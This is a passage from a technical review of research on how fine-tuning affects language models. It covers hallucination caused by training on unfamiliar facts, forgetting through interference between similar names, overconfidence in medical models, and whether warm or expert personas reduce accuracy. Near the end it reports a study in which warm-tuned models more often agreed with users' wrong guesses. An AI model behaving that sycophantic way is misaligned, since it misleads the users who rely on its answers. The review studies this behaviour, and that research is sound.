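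A similar test with trivia questions comes closer to how people use these models. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response instead. They trained another model with the same number of "I don't know" answers spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and it declined to answer both kinds about equally often. Developers therefore have to match expressions of doubt to the questions that their particular model can't answer, rather than add them at random.

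Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their half-Unknown training set. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while the model that always answered got 43% right and 57% wrong. The change removed more than half of the wrong answers but also some of the correct ones.

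Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, can also teach a model to guess. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When the model also lost 3 points for declining to answer, guessing could never score worse than declining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, guessing had a better expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to decline.

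Long answers are harder to correct because most of them mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. On average, 47% of the facts in its biographies were true. As the subjects became more obscure, the model gave about the same amount of detail, but more of it was false. For the little-known puppet show *Sam and Friends*, for example, it invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy.

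The researchers then continued training with a reward model, which scored the answers for accuracy. A reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5 raised the share of true facts in biographies to only 53%. GPT-3.5's text contained true statements that the smaller reward model could not verify, so the reward model learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. A reward model trained on the starting model's own writing, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, raised the share to 64%.

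### Mixed training sets and medical data

Later experiments suggest that the overall share of unknown facts can be misleading. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a model some of these facts through continued pretraining and withheld others, so they didn't have to estimate which ones it knew. When they then fine-tuned it on unknown facts about one attribute and known facts about the other three, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real-world questions.

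The harm was much smaller when the training data also included known facts about the affected attribute. Without them, even a few unknown facts caused a large drop. A medical training set could therefore do damage even if the model knows most of it, for instance if the model knows the common symptoms and treatments but none of the doses for rare diseases. Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer, and that training on a small number of known facts at the end largely reversed this.

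Two studies found that medical training data can harm a model when it conflicts with what the model has already learned. *KaFT* (2025) grouped 10,178 training questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA by how strongly the correct answer conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Training Llama 3 8B on the most conflicting group severely reduced its performance, while training on a group with milder conflict helped, much as MaybeKnown facts did for Gekhman and colleagues. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025) also found that conflicting medical data damaged a model's existing abilities. However, conflict isn't quite the same as ignorance, and correcting a firm but mistaken answer could have different effects from filling a gap.

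*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that more unfamiliar knowledge in the training answers made models less truthful, but that removing it made them less helpful.

The behaviour-cloning account fits Kang's results well, but it probably doesn't fully explain why models lose facts they already knew. Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss depended heavily on how closely the new names resembled familiar ones, and a general habit of guessing would not produce that pattern.

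### Why expert answers may contain many unknown facts

The closest available measurement uses answers written by volunteers, not experts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split such answers into separate claims and tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could recall each one. They asked five questions per claim and sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a correct answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. By this standard, the model knew 79.4% of the claims that required factual knowledge, so about a fifth were unknown. They also found that models trained only on known claims made fewer false statements.

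Answers by professionals probably contain a larger share of unknown facts. This is an inference, but Gekhman's data offer some indirect support. Only 5% of the facts about which country a place is in were Unknown to PaLM 2-S, compared with 53% of birthplaces and 54% of the facts about where people studied. A rare technical term, an exact dose or the citation for a court case is more like a birthplace than the country a place is in, because it applies to one particular thing, may appear in few documents, and is usually something a model can't work out from general knowledge. Citations are especially hard to get right because the author, title and year must all be correct.

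The inference is weaker for common topics. Metformin's kidney limit is on the drug's label and in many other documents, so a large model has probably learned it. The same training answer could be harmless for that model but teach a smaller model to guess.

A model trained on neutral-tone versions of the same answers would lose just as much accuracy if the only problem were copying facts the model does not know. In practice, though, developers who want a model to sound like an expert are likely to choose answers full of exact figures and references, because those details help an answer sound expert.

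## How learning new facts damages old ones

A habit of guessing explains why a fine-tuned model makes up answers it doesn't know. It explains less easily why the model also loses correct answers it gave before fine-tuning, which is called factual forgetting, because a model that knows Milan is in Italy has no need to guess. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for this forgetting.

The behavioural explanation, which extends the behaviour-cloning account, is that the habit of guessing spreads to questions the model could have answered correctly. If so, the loss should depend on how many unfamiliar answers the model copies and not on what the new names look like. The capacity explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount, so new facts push out old ones once it is nearly full. The loss should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.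 The interference explanation is that a model stores similar items in overlapping ways, so a change made for one item also alters similar ones. In that case, the loss should fall mainly on old facts that resemble the new ones.

### When the loss occurs

Kaplan and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 facts it knew firmly and 8,000 it did not know. They tested it on other firmly known facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. At first the model mainly learned to answer in the short format of the training data, and its accuracy on the test facts briefly rose. A 15-point fall began as the model started to memorize the unfamiliar facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. The model finished at 78%, compared with 96% for a copy trained only on known facts. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended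 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. On those it could recall with some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Training only on facts the model could already recall also did some harm. It reduced accuracy on facts the model could barely recall before training from about 16% to below 5%, whereas the mixed training set left it at about 14%. Training on easily recalled facts may make a model worse at retrieving those that are harder to recall.

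### A test with invented towns

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. They made some names by combining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country a place was in. They varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million.

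The model learned all the new facts in every run. Learning facts about a million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. When identifiers replaced the names, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or with identifiers made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million city-like names and by about 4 points with a million identifiers in their place.

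They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two representations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The table gives the loss after training on 10,000 facts with each kind of name.

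| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results are strong evidence against a simple capacity limit as the cause of forgetting, although the experiment probably never came close to one. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Recording an eight-character identifier and one of roughly 200 countries takes about 40 bits, so a million such facts would fill little more than 1% of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If pretraining had already filled the model, learning the identifiers should have done serious damage too.

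Capacity can still matter in small models with long pretraining. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with only 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalizing changes to their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only at the expense of its English. However, the researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether they recalled particular facts.

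The behavioural explanation is harder to rule out completely. A general habit of guessing should have caused the same damage with both kinds of name, but the damage differed. However, a model could learn a narrower habit of guessing whenever a name looks like a town, and this habit would also spread more readily to questions about Milan from "Bergadena" than from "Loc_fcfb46ee". Measurements inside the model favour interference. In all the runs that Kaplan and colleagues compared, the representations of real places moved by about 5% as the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at that level when the new names were identifiers, but reached about 11% when they were city-like.

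### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's factual memory as one large matrix, W. Each subject x has a key k(x), the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer y has a direction u(y), and a(x) is the correct answer for x. The memory is a sum over all the stored facts:

W = Σₓ u(a(x)) k(x)ᵀ

To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and gives each country the score

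s(y) = u(y)ᵀ W k(Milan)

The country with the highest score is the answer. If every key were at right angles to all the others, only Milan's own term would contribute to the sum. In practice, the keys of similar places overlap, so the countries of other places also affect Milan's scores.

Now the model trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". The training loss is smaller when the model gives Greece a higher probability, so one training step raises Greece's score and lowers the scores of the other countries in proportion to the probability each one had. In matrix form, the step adds

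ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them for Bergadena. Multiplying the addition by Milan's key gives the change in Milan's scores:

change in s(y) = η × u(y)ᵀ[u(Greece) − ū] × k(Bergadena)ᵀk(Milan)

The middle factor depends only on the answers. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, is the only one that involves Milan, so the disturbance to Milan is proportional to the overlap between its key and Bergadena's.

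As an invented example, suppose the model first gives Bergadena a probability of 0.5 of being in Italy and 0.1 of being in Greece. Let η be 1, and let the answer directions have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and lowers Italy's by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.98. If that lead was 3 points, learning four such towns in Greece would make the model place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, each step would reduce the lead by only 0.14, and it would take 22 towns.

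Real training sets assign new places to many countries, so the pushes partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues show that the typical disturbance grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and all the new ones. An old fact is more likely to be lost when S or the learning rate is high, and less likely when its correct answer had a large lead over the alternatives. This fits the heavier losses among facts that the model had learned less firmly.

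The account predicts which conditions should cause more forgetting, but not how much more. City-like names are only about 1.6 times as similar to real cities as identifiers are, yet they did five times the damage. Putting the measured similarities straight into the formula can also give the wrong order: S comes out about 40 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 city-like names, but the identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points and the city-like names a drop of 10.3. Much of the identifiers' measured similarity of 0.45 is probably common to almost any two inputs. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts have the same answer. However, the researchers' own measurements show the keys moving, and some of the new facts in their data did share an answer.

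### What this implies for drug names and case names

Many specialist terms resemble each other. Drug names are especially similar because the World Health Organization standardizes many of their endings to mark the type of drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models rely on these endings. Models tended to treat "dimicillin", an invented drug with the ending of ampicillin, as a real antibiotic. Of 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5-7B identified 206 mainly by their endings. Meditron3-7B, a medical model built from it, identified 204 this way, so medical fine-tuning had hardly changed this reliance. The models also sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending.

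If the overlap account holds for drug names, training a model on a new drug should disturb its answers about similar drugs. For example, if patients should not take an invented drug, "zelformin", with an eGFR below 45, training on this limit would push the model's answer for metformin from 30 towards 45. The same formula also implies that some overlap is harmless or even useful. If both drugs lower blood sugar, training on this fact about zelformin reinforces the correct answer for metformin. The risk comes from details that differ between similar drugs, such as doses, limits and interactions.

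This is an inference, since Mo and colleagues did not fine-tune models on new drugs and Kaplan and colleagues tested invented places. Case names seem vulnerable to the same problem, because thousands of them share surnames or begin with "United States v.", but neither study tested case names.

### Why rarely seen facts suffer

Much specialist knowledge is rare in general text, and fine-tuning can damage a model's recall of rare facts even when the training data contain nothing new. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) pretrained a small model on an artificial set of facts until it could reproduce all of them. Fine-tuning it on the facts it had seen least often still gave worse results than using the most common ones.

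One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Suppose the question is about an obscure actor's occupation. The model can use the person's name or the word "occupation", which by itself makes "actor" a reasonable guess. Each training step shifts attention towards whichever was more useful. A famous person's name is strongly linked to the answer, so training on famous people strengthens attention to names. An obscure person's name is only weakly linked to it, so training shifts attention to the word "occupation" instead. Because that word appears in every question about occupations, the shift affects answers about everyone, including people whose occupations the model knew.

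In a simplified model with one layer, Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's salience, S(s, r, a), as the strength with which the subject s alone points to the answer a for the relation r. They prove that the model can give a wrong answer when its attention to the subject falls to d / S(s, r, a) or below, where d is a constant. If d is 1, a drop in attention from 0.6 to 0.4 endangers a fact with a salience of 2, whose threshold is 0.5, but not a fact with a salience of 10, whose threshold is 0.1. Salience grows with the number of times a fact appears in pretraining.

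An experiment on full-sized models tested this with two training sets that had the same three answers (the USA, soccer and actor) but differed in how well known their subjects were. For example, one set asked for the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the other asked for that of Edwin Wallock, a much more obscure actor. The test used only questions with other answers, so repeating a training answer could not help. The model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. They did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as the questions became more obscure. The model trained on well-known subjects also gave more attention to the subject's name.

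Other researchers disagree about whether attention is responsible. Dang and colleagues also found weaker attention to names after training on unknown facts. In their experiments, errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, even when the meaning was different. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that attention patterns changed very little when a model trained on invented biographies forgot old ones. A small network with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting, which suggests that the damage was in the stored associations. The results may differ because the tasks did. The biographies kept the same form throughout, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' models had to learn a new question format, and attention may shift when a model has to do that.

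### Erased, or only harder to recall

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still store the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from recall for 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if a model can supply it when given the text that preceded it in the original passage. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first show there.

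GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When models of this kind could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

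Smaller models store fewer facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. *Inside-Out* (2025) also found that models contain knowledge they do not express. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, scores based on a model's internal signals revealed more correct knowledge than scores based on its outputs. The average gap was 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model.

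Neither of these studies compared models before and after fine-tuning. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*. They first trained models to memorize a set of facts perfectly. After further training on other unfamiliar facts, recall of one set of trivia answers fell from 100% to an average of 39.8%. When the further training used chat, code or mathematics instead, recall fell to 57.9%.

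In one comparison, adding a tenth of the old facts to this non-factual training raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%. The repeated facts could account for at most 10 percentage points of that increase, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the model still stored many of the others but could not retrieve them. However, the repeated facts were present throughout the second round of training, so they may have prevented some forgetting rather than reversed it. When the second round taught new facts, adding old ones in the same way never brought recall above 60%.

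Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, with a separate list of hometowns, employers and other details for each group. When they fine-tuned it on new people with details from the second list, recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data never included the first group, so the facts that came back can't have been erased.

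Overlapping keys again explain the damage. All questions about hometowns have something in common, so their keys share a component. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model towards the second list, and the shared component means this also moves the representations of the old facts, all in the same direction. This shift hides the answers from the first list but leaves the differences between individual people largely intact. Once the model has learned the new people one by one, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training undoes it. But smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline.

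New details drawn from both lists caused only the slow decline in recall. The choice of answers therefore mattered here, whereas it made almost no difference in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with towns. Palit and colleagues varied whether old and new facts used the same answers and tracked recall over time, so they could detect a temporary collapse that a single overall loss figure would not explain.

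The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on one of two kinds of new fact. When the facts described invented people with random details, recall of old facts collapsed and recovered as before, but when they linked real products to their manufacturers, recall never recovered. A product's type is a clue to its maker, as a car model is to a carmaker, so the common shift remained useful and training never removed it. Most of the old facts were still in the model, because the researchers could restore most of the lost answers by removing the single strongest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

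Specialist facts are probably more like the facts about products than the facts about invented people, because the ending of a drug's name is a clue to its use and a court's name is a clue to the kind of case it hears. A medical or legal model could therefore keep giving wrong answers about facts it still stores, no matter how long it is trained. Palit and colleagues did not test specialist text, and OLMo 2 1B was the only pretrained model they used.

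## Specialist vocabulary and overconfidence

In one of Keng and Sun's tests, extra training on medical text did not make a language model better at identifying what medical terms mean. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of the same model that had this extra training. The models read an extract from a patient's record and picked the definition of a term from five similar options. The general model got 76.1% of the 1,495 questions right, and the medical model got 74.1%. The medical model wasn't clearly worse, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant.

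In the other test, the models had to decide whether a term in a record was medical jargon, which the prompt defined as terminology that a layperson would not understand. Half of the 2,990 terms counted as jargon, so guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%. The difference is statistically clear, and the general model also scored higher with four other versions of the prompt.

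The medical model misclassified 368 terms that the general model got right. In 367 of those cases, it labeled an ordinary term as jargon, such as "elevated", "consumption" or "vaccination". The general model misclassified another 197 terms that the medical model got right, and in 196 of those cases it labeled jargon as ordinary, such as "dressings" on a surgical wound. The medical model also assigned higher probabilities to its wrong answers. Each model scores the two possible answers, and the gap between the scores determines the probability. The average gap was 3.04 for the medical model's errors and 1.64 for the general model's, which correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 84% for the wrong answer.

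Some of these errors are open to dispute. Keng and Sun took all their terms from a list that medical experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. They then relabelled a term as ordinary if an automatic comparison found its medical definition close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. When the medical model labelled "vaccination" as jargon, its answer was counted as an error but matched the experts' judgment. The calibration results are harder to dismiss, because the medical model was also overconfident on the definition test, where the correct answer doesn't depend on that relabelling.

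### Which parts of the model changed

Keng and Sun then looked for the cause inside the two models. Each has 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 32 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the total to score the possible answers. The score for an answer y is therefore a sum over the components:

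score(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ × u(y)ᵀCⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the output of component j, u(y) is the direction that represents the answer y, and the weight wⱼ is normally 1. This lets us calculate which answer each component favours on its own and how often that answer is right.

The same four components did best on the definition test in both models, and the full rankings were similar. Medical training appeared to have left the knowledge of medical terms in the same part of the network and strengthened a few existing components that favoured the answer "jargon". To test this, the researchers froze both models and used 1,200 examples to learn new weights for the components. In the medical model, this cut the weights of one attention head and one feed-forward block almost to zero, and accuracy on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. In the general model, the same two weights fell only to 0.39 and 0.27, and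 accuracy dropped by one percentage point.

The paper's abstract describes this as closing the gap with the general model, but the gap shrank by only about half. The two components were also among the more accurate ones on the definition test, so the signal they carry seems to help the model with a term's meaning but mislead it about whether a layperson would know the term.

These results all come from one pair of models, so UltraMedical's particular training data or procedure could be responsible, rather than medical text in general. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use. Their method also misses indirect effects, where one component changes the input to a later one.

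### Why familiar facts raise confidence too far

Overconfidence can also arise without specialist vocabulary. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, traced it to training examples that the model could already answer. They used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into known and unknown, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized mixtures of the two. Expected calibration error grew with the share of known questions, and one known question for every four unknown ones increased it. They found the same pattern in Llama 2, Qwen and Mistral models, and in medical exam questions that they had rewritten to have open answers.

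The training loss helps explain this. Suppose a model already gives the correct option a probability of 0.7. Its answer is right, so training can't improve its accuracy on that question, but raising the probability to 0.99 still cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.01. Training on thousands of such examples makes the model favour its first choice more strongly, including on questions where that choice is wrong.

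When Wang and colleagues trained only on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both correct and incorrect answers. When they trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence was noticeably lower for wrong answers than for correct ones.

Deleting known examples is not a dependable solution. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one test but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps all the data and changes the loss instead:

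L = L_CE + I × α × L_cal

L_CE is the usual loss, L_cal penalizes excessive confidence, and α sets the strength of that penalty. One version of the penalty, label smoothing, pulls the model's prediction slightly towards giving every option equal probability. The switch I is 1 for known examples and 0 for unknown ones, so the penalty applies only to known examples.

Testing every example with repeated questions would be too slow during training. CogCalib therefore treats an example as known if its current loss is below a threshold, which is updated as training proceeds. It starts only after a short initial stage, because even a familiar answer can have a high loss until the model has learned the expected format. The shortcut matched the slower method on more than 98% of multiple-choice examples and about 84% of open ones.

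Across five multiple-choice tests, the version with label smoothing had an average calibration error of 0.045, compared with 0.145 for ordinary fine-tuning, and its average accuracy was slightly higher (84.4% compared with 83.8%). The benefit carried over to other subjects. Among models trained on medical exam questions, CogCalib reduced calibration error from 0.226 to 0.141 on law questions and from 0.165 to 0.088 on health questions, with almost no change in accuracy. When the researchers applied the penalty to every example or to a random selection, accuracy fell because the penalty interfered with learning material the model didn't already know.

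### The conflict over unknown facts

Wang and colleagues' results are in tension with the research on hallucination. If training on unknown facts leads a model to guess and damages what it already knows, developers should remove those facts from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta applied this idea when instruction-tuning Llama 3, choosing examples that matched the model's existing knowledge. But Wang and colleagues' models became most overconfident when trained on facts they already knew. No published study appears to have measured both effects in the same training runs, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

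Wang and colleagues' results may conflict less with Gekhman's than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they removed known examples, but they mostly tested models on questions like those in the training data, where learning new material helps. Gekhman and Kaplan tested whether models could still recall separate facts they had learned earlier.

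A model can also be well calibrated and still hallucinate often. The model in the earlier metformin example gave each of four kidney limits a probability of 0.25. It would be perfectly calibrated if it was right a quarter of the time, but the other three quarters of its answers would be wrong. Good calibration helps a patient only if the software displays the probability or withholds the answer when the probability is low.

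### Calibration after fine-tuning on other tasks

Outside these controlled mixtures, fine-tuning does not consistently make a model's confidence a better or worse guide to the quality of its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and 12 ways of measuring confidence. After fine-tuning, confidence was a worse guide in 112 combinations and a better one in 104. About 40% of the changes in each direction were statistically significant. The study measured whether better answers received higher confidence, not whether 80% confidence meant 80% accuracy.

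Confidence measures based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reading comprehension beyond its first pass through the data, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of its test answers, and the reverse happened for only 12%. Measures based on how much repeated answers varied tended towards underconfidence. On some tasks, confidence was slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data, whether or not they were correct.

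That last result suggests how expert style could inflate confidence. An answer that sounds like the physicians in the training data will contain many words to which the model assigns high probability, and these can raise the average token probability even if the dose is wrong. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Less Data Approximates More*. Writing in fields such as medicine and finance often has a definitive tone, so training on it may encourage assertive answers that go beyond the model's knowledge. They offer this as a reason for developing their method, not as an experimental result. The scientific models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested only partly fit the idea that expert style inflates confidence, since average token probability rose in three of them and fell in four.

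Fine-tuning can improve stated confidence if the training examples teach it directly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4.1-mini. One learned to report how consistently it gave the same answer, and the other learned to report how often answers with that level of consistency were correct. The second version had a calibration error 0.27 lower but was no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

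### Medical models

Medical models show the same mix of gains and losses. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) compares general and medical models of similar size from the same families. The table below gives some of its results on 100 MedQA questions. Confidence is the average probability of the chosen option, so a model is overconfident on average if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

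| General model → medical model | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral 7B | 38% → 36% | 91% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → MedQwen2.5 7B | 49% → 52% | 89% → 60% |
| Qwen3 8B → Qwen3 8B Biomedical | 56% → 72% | 69% → 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B → MedLlama 3.2 3B | 54% → 55% | 51% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Meditron3 8B | 66% → 59% | 62% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → MediChat Llama 3 8B | 66% → 44% | 62% → 68% |

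BioMistral was only two points less accurate than the general Mistral model, and it was far less overconfident. MediChat was much less accurate and much more overconfident than Llama 3.1, but it is based on the earlier Llama 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. The three medical models whose calibration improved most belong to families whose general models were already overconfident. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

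In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions and concluded that biomedical models often appeared overconfident, probably because of their specialist training. On questions about medical procedures, OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model, at 71.5%, but also the worst calibrated.

In another of their tests, however, the overconfident model was Llama 3.1 70B, a general model. For each question, the researchers used repeated answers to build a set of options that should include the correct one 90% of the time. Llama's sets averaged 1.08 options and included the correct answer only 85.5% of the time, while OpenBioLLM's averaged 1.40 options and included it 90.1% of the time.

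The evidence from models that answer questions about medical images is also ambiguous. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models to state their confidence in answers to 1,179 questions. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, had an average calibration error of 0.443, compared with 0.327 and 0.277 for two general models. Du and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning on medical data caused the higher error. But LLaVA-Med was not fine-tuned from either general model, and another medical model, MedVLM-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest error, 0.256. Neither medical model's stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than chance.

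A specialist model may inherit its overconfidence from an instruction-tuned starting model. Terranova and colleagues and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) both found that instruction tuning made calibration worse. In the latter study, the chat format made no difference to this effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can add to the overconfidence.

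*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models on medical images. All eight were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. Overconfidence in a medical model therefore doesn't show that medical training caused it.

Much of this error in confidence is easy to correct after training. Byun and colleagues fitted a curve to answers already marked right or wrong, then used it to convert a model's raw confidence into a more realistic figure. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error in stated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042. The curve changes the numbers but not their order, so a doctor who checks only the 20 least confident answers would check the same 20 with or without the correction.

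## Does a change of persona alone reduce accuracy?

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of an expert persona. Doing so would require training models on answers that state the same facts and differ only in how they sound. The best-controlled training studies concern warmth instead, and their results conflict on whether a warmer tone does any harm.

### Warm and cold versions of the same answers

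*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) began with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 answers in them to be more empathetic and informal, under instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on all the rewritten answers.

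The warm models and their starting models then answered the same questions in free text. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 5.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase to 6.99 points.

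Four of the five warm models scored about the same as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and all five did so on school mathematics problems. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. In the larger models, the extra errors therefore seem to come more from a change in how the models use their knowledge in free-form answers than from forgetting facts.

Part of that change was a greater tendency to agree with the user. When users added a wrong guess to their question, the warm models had error rates 11 points higher than their starting models. The gap was also wider than usual, at 11.9 points, when users said they were sad. An expert persona has no obvious tendency to agree, so these results may not apply to a model that sounds like a physician. The rise in errors on plain trivia questions is more relevant, because those questions contain no opinion to agree with.

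To check whether fine-tuning would cause the errors whatever the tone, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the starting models' to 13 points lower. They concluded that warmth probably caused the loss of accuracy.

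### A control with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the right comparison is a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, ShareGPT, and made three training sets. The first kept ChatGPT's original answers as a neutral-tone control, the second used warm rewrites made with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions, and the third matched the tone to the type of question. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each set.

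The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points, with the neutral-tone model first and the warm model second. Medical-o1 tests medical reasoning, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its statements elsewhere.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
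| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Medical-o1 | −1 / −2 | −12 / −14 | −10 / −10 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
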